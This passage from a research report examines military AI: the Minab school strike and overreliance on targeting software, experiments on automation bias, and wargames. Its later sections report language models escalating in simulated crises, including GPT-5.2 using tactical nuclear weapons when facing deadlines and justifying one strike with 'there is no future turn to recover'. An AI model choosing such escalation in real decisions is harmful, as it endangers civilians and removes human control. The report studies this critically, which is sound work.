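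The claim that AI contributed comes mainly from Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. According to Erfan's summary, the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Staff had relied on the targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, is stronger than this finding, which lists overreliance on AI as one of four causes.

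Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person still made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns in Klare's article that human approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply rely on the machine's output.

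A recommendation from Maven might have made the old entry seem more reliable. Just Security suggests that AI may have "laundered" the mistake into the strike plans. A planner who opens a ten-year-old file may wonder what has changed since, but may assume that someone has already checked if the same building appears in a new, ranked list next to a suggested weapon. This is plausible, but testing it would require evidence of what the planners saw and what they believed Maven had verified. The interviews that CENTCOM has restricted are the obvious source of that evidence.

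The alerts complicate an explanation based on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, because senior officers overrode the software's warnings that the data were old. If planners also trusted Maven's recommendation, they accepted the output that let them go faster while ignoring the warnings that would have slowed them down. Their wish for speed would then explain more than any general deference to computers.

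Bloomberg's findings are consistent with Crootof's argument, since institutions choose both to rely on software for work that analysts used to do and to go to war with databases that are not connected. The two differ over what to fix. If the institution is at fault, new software will not help much until the Pentagon restores the staff and procedures, but if the main problem is that tools can't share information, better software might prevent the next such strike.

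Some targeting experts suggest that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and pass any discrepancy to a person, The Decoder reports. After the Los Angeles Times investigation, the Pentagon announced an initiative to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A map comparison would probably have flagged the Minab school, which public mapping data already showed, and would have taken almost no time. It would not find a school that opened last month or families sheltering in a warehouse. Alerts from the new software would also be useless if commanders could dismiss them as they reportedly dismissed earlier ones.

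### Whether a slower campaign would have caught the error

The answer depends on the step in the process.

| Failure | Effect of a slower campaign |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody updated the entry after the building became a school | None, because the mistake was about ten years old |
| The analyst's note of 2019 did not reach the target database | None, unless someone searched the other tool |
| Officers bypassed the alerts about old intelligence | Probably large, because they did so to avoid delay |
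| CENTCOM may have skipped optional vetting | Large if vetting included recent images, otherwise small |
| More missiles followed the first | Large only if someone was watching the school and could stop them |

The American military had years of peace in which to correct the entry, and its staff looked at the building several times without doing so. Another month of reading the same database would have given the same result. A recent picture could have revealed the mistake, and checking one building against a recent picture takes minutes.

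Acting on the alerts need not have taken long either. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 first-day targets carried a warning about old data, and that an analyst needed half an hour to compare each one with current images and maps. Twenty analysts on ten-hour shifts would finish the 200 hours of work in one day. A full review, at eight hours per target, would take the same team 16 days. A commander who assumes that any check means a full review may reject checking as impossible, even though the short comparison would have been enough to notice a playground. The commander could also strike the other 600 targets first and hold the flagged ones until an analyst had checked them.

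The military had a real reason to attack many targets at once. Surprise matters most in the first hours of a war, because ships can leave port and officers can leave their headquarters once the bombing begins. Delaying the whole attack might also have given Iran time to discover it. But buildings cannot move, and the United States and Israel had chosen the date, so the time pressure to strike fixed sites like the one in Minab was almost entirely induced. Officers could have removed that building from the first wave without delaying the war.

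The hour of the attack also mattered. At three in the morning the classrooms would have been empty, and a strike based on the same wrong entry would have destroyed only a building in Minab. Planners who believed they were striking a naval facility had no reason to think about school hours, though they might have preferred to strike at night to protect people living near the base.

A pause after the first missile could have saved the children in the prayer room, but only if the military had been watching the site, had recognised them and could still have stopped the other missiles. Just Security says that investigators must establish whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts or the military had programmed all the missiles in advance.

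## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public

Bloomberg's sources said that overreliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check what the planners believed. In an experiment, researchers can give people advice they know is right or wrong and count how often people follow it. This lets them measure both automation bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output when it deserves trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) studied algorithm aversion in forecasting, where people often preferred a human forecaster to a better formula, and found that little was known about when and why this happens.

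Lawyers and ethicists who write about targeting software mostly worry about automation bias, but the experiments with military participants have found less of it than these writers expected.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes. Some learned that the intelligence came from software, and others that it came from intelligence officers.

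People approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially when the strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm. The second experiment gave participants more of the information behind each recommendation. According to the abstract, this reduced the aversion to the software and led to more thoughtful evaluations, but Shereshevsky writes that it eliminated the gap between the groups. He adds that the study found no evidence of automation bias, and he calls the research a single study with clear limitations. He reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is unclear how many strikes the extra caution would prevent.

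Comparing software with human analysts can show that people trust software less than they trust colleagues, but it can't show whether they trust software the right amount. Suppose that only 40 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval. If officers approve 70 when a colleague proposes them and 60 when software does, they are averse to the software but still approve at least 20 of its proposals that they should have rejected.

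The gap may have closed because the explanations made people more willing to approve the software's targets. In that case, a more transparent system would lead to more strikes. Whether that would be a good result depends on whether the targets were sound or the explanations only made weak evidence look thorough.

Some of the differences reflected the participants rather than the software. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the paper's abstract, and a commenter who read the paper adds that approval rates were higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. Another commenter wonders whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. That could help reconcile the experiment with the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, although the officers there also had a queue of names to get through.

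### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin measured both errors directly, using a task with right and wrong answers. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Each cadet judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

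After five practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets did five easier rounds and then five harder ones. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing.

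Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
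| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of error when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figure in the last row is about twice the rate of wrong switches because it excludes the rounds in which the AI was right. It is more useful for targeting because it estimates how often a person fails to reject a bad recommendation. For the cadets, the estimate is about one time in twelve, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

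Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at recognising the aircraft. During practice, the civilians did little better than a coin toss. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were all at an American academy and did the task three years after the civilians, who came from nine countries, so something other than training could still be responsible.

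The aversion figures probably overstate how much people distrusted the AI. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds should have included it. The published total is close to that, at 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed were counted as "rejecting" correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

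The cadets paid more attention to claims about testing than to whether the adviser was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. An officer in wartime may also have to take a developer's word for how well a system works, especially in a place where nobody has tested it.

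The civilians came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers worse at using targeting software if it gives them confidence before they learn how the software fails.

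### When people follow random advice

The strongest evidence of automation bias comes from members of the public who could not check their answers. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated drone warfare. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

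The robot disagreed with them at random in half of the rounds.

| | University sample | Online sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online sample, people who gave in to the robot so often did worse than if they had tossed a coin. This can happen because when someone is usually right, a random objection to their judgement is usually wrong. They gave in even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. The robot's appearance made little difference, and even a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's minds 65.1 per cent of the time.

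Participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they kept some reluctance to kill. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been more confident at first than those who changed them. On average, people in the online sample rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

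### When trainee officers ignore the software

An Australian experiment found no detectable effect of AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In the clips, a stranger appeared holding a gun or something harmless, such as a camera. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

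Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly, but the object in the stranger's hand often did. For the clearer version of the first set of clips, the published estimates imply that trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle and about 29 per cent when he had a camera, averaged across clothing and labels. Accurate labels should have helped most in the camera clips, where trainees were shooting people they should have spared.

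With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a real effect. In the second set of clips, for example, the coefficient for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a substantial benefit. Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, and they think this may have led some trainees to ignore the labels.

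### Why the findings point in different directions

These results may differ partly because some participants could check the answer for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image and deferred to the robot most of the time. The Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands and relied on what they saw, even when it misled them. Kahn's cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and seldom accepted a wrong answer. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis, but it suggests that a faster tempo could increase deference by leaving less time to check. An officer with an hour to decide can telephone another unit or look at older footage, but one with only a minute may be as unable to check the software as Holbrook's participants were to check the robot.

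The Israeli study fits less well, because its participants could not verify the targets and still preferred intelligence from a human analyst. Because many civilians might be killed, they may have wanted a person to share responsibility for the decision. Holbrook's participants also faced a choice about killing, but they compared the robot with their own uncertain memory rather than with a professional analyst.

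Aversion to software is also different from restraint. A sceptical officer may save lives by refusing a strike that a system proposes, but the same scepticism can get children killed when the system warns that they are in the building. Senior officers reportedly overrode alerts about old data before the attack on Minab, and the Australian trainees did no better when they had an accurate label. An experiment that reports only how often people "trust AI" can therefore fail to show which mistakes they are likely to make.

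Asking people about their trust is even less informative. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read about an invented military technology and rated their trust in working with it on a five-point scale. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, no participant who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality.

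These answers show what people consider proper, but people may defer to a machine without noticing. Holbrook's participants might also have said beforehand that they would never let a robot's random advice decide whom to kill.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, examined blame, a separate pressure on operators. In three experiments with the American public, they varied a system's autonomy and measured how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. An operator who expects the blame has a reason to check the software carefully. But if superiors also punish delay, the operator may be blamed or punished whether or not they take time to check.

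### Nuclear threats backed by automated systems

Experiments can also examine escalation, though so far they have produced more evidence about automation than about speed. In *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), members of the British Parliament and two samples of the British public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against taking certain kinds of military action to help. The researchers randomly assigned each person a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that left the launch to people, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

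The argument behind the experiment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can frighten the other into swerving. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine may make a suicidal threat believable, because fear will not stop the machine from launching.

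People found explicit threats more credible than the vague one, and were more willing to back down in response, whether the threats were automated or left to people. There was weaker evidence that automation made explicit threats more credible or more effective. Some evidence of this appeared in all three samples, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe these results as somewhat inconsistent.

Compared with the vague threat, automated threats also made people in the public samples see Russia as more dangerous and raised their support for military spending. Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely than a human-controlled one to cause an accidental nuclear launch, but the members of Parliament did not.

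If the small advantage is real, it gives governments a reason to remove people from launch decisions, which would add to the dangers of false alarms. It could also make the threatened side hold back in the short run and arm itself afterwards. But the experiment varied who would decide whether to launch, not how long they had to decide, and an automated system could replace human decision-makers even if it waited a week.

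### Time, workload and orders

None of these studies isolated the effect of available time, number of cases or instructions from superiors. A direct test of whether tempo erodes restraint would vary one of these among similar people.

| Study | Time for each decision | Number of cases | Pressure from superiors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Abstract mentions no variation | Abstract mentions no variation | Abstract mentions no variation |
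| Kahn and colleagues | 10 or 7 seconds, alongside changes in difficulty | Ten for everyone | None |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Unlimited for the decision | Twelve for everyone | None |
| Dobos and colleagues | Clips of about 20 seconds | Twelve for everyone | None |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Not part of the design | One scenario | Not part of the design |

Kahn and colleagues came closest, with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds. But the time limit appears to have changed along with how much of the aircraft people could see, so either the time limit or the hidden tail could have caused any extra mistakes in the harder rounds. The main analysis also left those rounds out, because nobody could check the advice when a feature was completely hidden.

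Holbrook's participants had no time limit once the image had reappeared, so rushed decisions cannot explain why they deferred to the robot. Giving reviewers more time would probably achieve little if they have nothing to check. Holbrook and colleagues do suggest having people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals.

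The most serious omission from these experiments may be pressure from superiors. In Gaza, officers described commanders who wanted more targets, but none of the laboratory tasks included a commander. A cadet who resists a wrong answer on a survey might still accept it from a system that a colonel has praised. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

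### What research on time pressure adds

These studies leave out time pressure partly because their designers thought its effects were already known. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that earlier research had firmly established how task difficulty and time constraints affect reliance on automation, and that time constraints make automation bias more likely. They therefore concentrated on knowledge and trust. Much of that earlier research was done in medicine and other civilian fields.

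In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' results with help from an AI and varied how long they spent on each case. With more time, people were less likely to stay with the AI's prediction when it was wrong. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles to solve with AI help. Time pressure changed how people used different kinds of help, and the effects depended on whether a person tended to overrely on AI.

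Research on automation also suggests that better software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. With a faster system, the reviewer would reach that point sooner, possibly on the first day.

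The basic mechanism should transfer to targeting, because people with less time will check less, and accepting the answer on the screen is the easiest way to finish. The size of the effect may not transfer, since the volunteers in these studies faced cases that took seconds or minutes, with no lives at stake. A trained analyst might recognise a bad file almost immediately. Cutting a review from 30 minutes to 15 might then do no harm, while cutting it to one minute might do a great deal. Experiments with puzzles cannot show at what point shorter reviews become harmful.

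Armies can also let reviewers leave a case undecided, an option that puzzle-solvers lack. The effect of haste then depends on what happens to targets that nobody reviews in time. Haste could reduce the number of strikes if those targets come off the list, but would increase it if they stay on the list unless somebody objects.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A decisive experiment would use officers and analysts who do targeting work, a realistic interface, and case files for which the researchers know the correct answers. Suppose each participant reviews 60 proposed strikes in a day. Six would hit civilians or civilian buildings, which a careful reader could discover from the available material. Some of the others would be lawful but have little military value.

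Half of the participants would get one minute for each file and the other half five, with breaks so that both groups finished at the same time. Time and workload normally change together, so the researchers would need to separate them. They could keep the time for each file fixed and tell some participants that 20 more files were waiting and others that 2,000 were. Every hour, a senior officer would ask some participants how many targets they had approved and the rest what mistakes they had found. In every group, the researchers would label half of the files as coming from software and half as coming from a human analyst.

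The main measure would be how many of the six unlawful strikes each person approved. Approvals of the marginal targets would measure avoidable force, which no existing study was designed to isolate.

| Result when reviewers have less time | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| More unlawful approvals, equally for software and human sources | Haste weakens checking, whoever prepared the file |
| More unlawful approvals, mainly for files from software | Haste increases automation bias |
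| More approvals of marginal targets only | Legal checks survive, but the habit of holding back weakens |
| More approvals only when the senior officer asks for numbers | The commander's incentives matter more than the clock |
| Fewer approvals of every kind | Hurried reviewers refuse when in doubt |

The experiment would need only a few hundred people. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 10 per cent of unlawful strikes when they have five minutes and 15 per cent when they have one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 686 reviews of unlawful strikes in each group. Because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, they would need more reviews than this. A modest correlation of 0.1 would raise the number by half, to about 1,030. If each person reviewed six unlawful strikes, the experiment would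 need 172 people in each group, or 344 in all.

Testing whether the senior officer's questions make haste more dangerous would require about four times as many people, roughly 1,376, if that extra effect were also five percentage points. *Black Box Warfare* recruited 2,015 people, so a study of this size is possible.

Another group could test the claim that people use saved time to take more care. They would receive files already organised by software, and could use the extra time to check the location again, wait for new images or review more targets. If most chose to review more targets even without a commander pushing them, Stewart and Hinds would have good grounds for doubting that faster analysis makes forces more patient.

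Even a well-designed experiment lasts only a day or two, and its participants know that nobody will die. It could not show whether officers become less careful over months of approving strikes, or whether an army comes to regard a one-minute review as normal. Armed forces could study this themselves during long exercises by inserting files they know to be wrong and recording how many pass review in the first week and in the tenth.

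## Wargames and simulated crises

Researchers use wargames to study escalation because players face the other side's reply to their choices and have to choose again. In most experiments on military judgement, people never see what follows from their choices. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so wargames are among the few sources of evidence about how one might start. In many recent games, the players are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

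### RAND's game at machine speed

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame set in a future East Asia. China is the dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four have AI and autonomous weapons. Lead author Yuna Wong said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that a question in the game was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if both sides make decisions at machine speed.

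The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fire automatically. China watched the exercise but did not intervene.

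Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. When the game ended, the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

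RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The published moves are better evidence that the players were surprised than that speed caused the escalation. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell what it was for, and it might have confused them just as much if a staff had spent a week planning it. The allies sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which sounds like a deliberate choice. RAND describes one game, with no slower version for comparison.

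The first deaths had a more visible effect. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but Wong said that after the deaths "it was a different game". In the feedback model of escalation, the deaths seem to have made each reply larger, regardless of the time between them.

RAND also compared how the two sides combined people and machines. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into danger. China left many decisions to AI but had people on its ships and submarines. RAND judged the allied arrangement less likely to escalate, because people could intervene and losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. However, the allies spent much of the game reacting to China, and an army that considered only this result might delegate more to its machines. Uncrewed ships and aircraft also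 had a drawback for restraint, because China may have seen little risk in attacking them, and those attacks led to the sinking of the submarine.

### Human players and an AI system near Taiwan

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has run a game about a crisis between the United States and China for several years. In a player brief (Hoover Institution, 2023), Chinese aircraft, including an unusually large group of bombers, enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone in April 2026. The next month, the United States promises Taiwan advanced anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles.

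In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese general in a version of this game in autumn 2025, alongside political staffers and China specialists. A naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. The hub had never been used in combat and had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one of 40 vessels about 87 per cent of the time.

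Keating's group switched the hub on but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later in the scenario, it malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway. The malfunction was scripted, so it does not show how often human approval would fail to prevent a mistake. The players' own choices are more informative, and every group kept the hub under human control even as the crisis got worse.

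That is some evidence that people do not readily hand lethal decisions to machines under pressure. But the players were talking around a conference table, where a delay of a few seconds posed no risk to their ship. The game did not test whether having less time to decide made them more willing to delegate.

Other games, in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, varied how much experienced national security players knew about a rival's AI. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) compared remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, but they were studying how well the vehicles fought.

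In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human council and an AI council advised on the same Taiwan crisis. The AI council produced long lists covering nearly every angle, including evacuation and humanitarian aid, while the human council focused on a few large decisions. A hurried staff might benefit from a reminder to evacuate civilians, but reading the whole list could also use up the time it needed for the main decision.

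### The first games between language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount the results in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Every model escalated at first, none reduced the overall violence as the game went on, and sudden jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern.

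GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five models not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most, which suggests that such training can make a model more restrained. Elbaum and Panter also describe a study in which Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 geopolitical scenarios. One small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

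These studies had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the Hoover scenario to both 107 national security experts and language models. The players advised the American president on rules of engagement while an aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

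### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied longer crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games in total.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a number but did not show the numbers to the models. A full-scale conventional assault counted as 80, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward as 175, a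 first tactical nuclear strike as 450, a threat against major cities as 850 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. A side could also win earlier by getting five points ahead in territory.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The other two models' average level of escalation hardly changed.

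| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games between copies of the same model. The averages are rough because the steps on Payne's scale are not equal. Still, the claim that deadlines make language models escalate would be wrong for two of the three models, Claude and Gemini. Both already chose aggressive actions without a deadline, so they had less restraint to lose.

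GPT-5.2's earlier restraint also made its later attacks more effective. In one 12-turn game, Claude was nearly four points ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on a nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Payne argues that a safety test without deadlines could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which included a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model chose was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, whether a threat or a strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

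### Why a deadline is different from hurried thinking

Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns but not how long the models could think about each one. The tournament produced about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 words for each side in each turn. GPT-5.2 therefore reached its most violent decisions after plenty of deliberation. The result has little bearing on an analyst in Gaza who has 20 seconds to review a file. It is more relevant to the German generals of July 1914, who had days to think but believed their advantage over Russia was running out.

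A fixed last turn also removes an important reason for restraint, because a leader who fires a nuclear weapon on that turn faces no later reply. In a competition for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was losing on the final turn, used a tactical nuclear weapon, and won. Its explanation was that "there is no future turn to recover". A real enemy could still retaliate after such an attack, and would probably have nuclear weapons of its own.

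Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit, which suggests that the limit itself mattered. But these games also used different scenarios from the games without deadlines.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the models were told was at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance test | None | Allies may defect if the leader looks weak |
| Power transition, in two versions | None | A rising power is challenging a declining one |
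| Resource race | 15 turns | The side with more territory takes all the minerals |
| First strike | 15 turns | The side that strikes first will probably survive |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means the end of the government |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Both sides need a strategic territory |

The instructions for the first-strike scenario said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Those for regime survival mentioned the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons, and then said that all options must be considered. Either set of instructions could encourage a model to use nuclear weapons, with or without a deadline. The resource race is better evidence that the deadline had an effect, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there even though the prompt did not mention them.

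Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He briefly mentions that GPT-5.2 chose to de-escalate in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, which had no enforced deadline. Those rounds would be the better comparison, but they are not among the nine open-ended games in the main results. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents, playing Claude three times with a deadline and three times without, but Gemini five times with a deadline and once without.

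The small number of games matters less for this finding. The rise from 17 to 100 per cent was from one case in six to eight in eight, counting both sides of the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. If deadlines and scenarios made no difference and the cases were independent, chance would produce a split this extreme about three times in 1,000. Something other than chance probably changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, but the statistics cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario that came with it.

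GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice in the tournament, both times because of an accident rule. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the rule had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving it one to three steps further up the scale. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

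Even allowing for the accidents, GPT-5.2's choices are unsafe, because a player that escalates to a high level leaves little room for error, even if it intends to stop. An accidental escalation of three steps from the lowest nuclear level, announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, leads to a nuclear threat. The same accident after multiple tactical strikes leads to the destruction of cities.

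To study haste itself, a researcher could run the resource race with and without a 15-turn limit, and in each version allow the models either 100 or 2,000 words of reasoning per turn. This would separate any effect of the turn limit from any effect of brief deliberation. With human players, the researcher could vary how many minutes they have to discuss each move.

### Whether the rules produce the escalation

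Payne's scoring also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. Escalation had a downside because fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the game had no negotiated peace that could benefit both. A side that made a small concession while its opponent attacked would normally lose territory, so the models may have made no concessions because they understood the game.

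No people played Payne's game, so it's unclear whether they would have behaved better than the models. Generals or students who wanted to win might also have learned to threaten cities. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain leaders during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but an imaginary nuclear war would not frighten human players much either.

Newer games cast further doubt on the idea that models escalate whatever the circumstances. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute into a crisis. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely, whereas Payne's had chosen from a menu. The two sides carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons,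 and the models again found a way out of the crisis. The game turned nuclear only when Red was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

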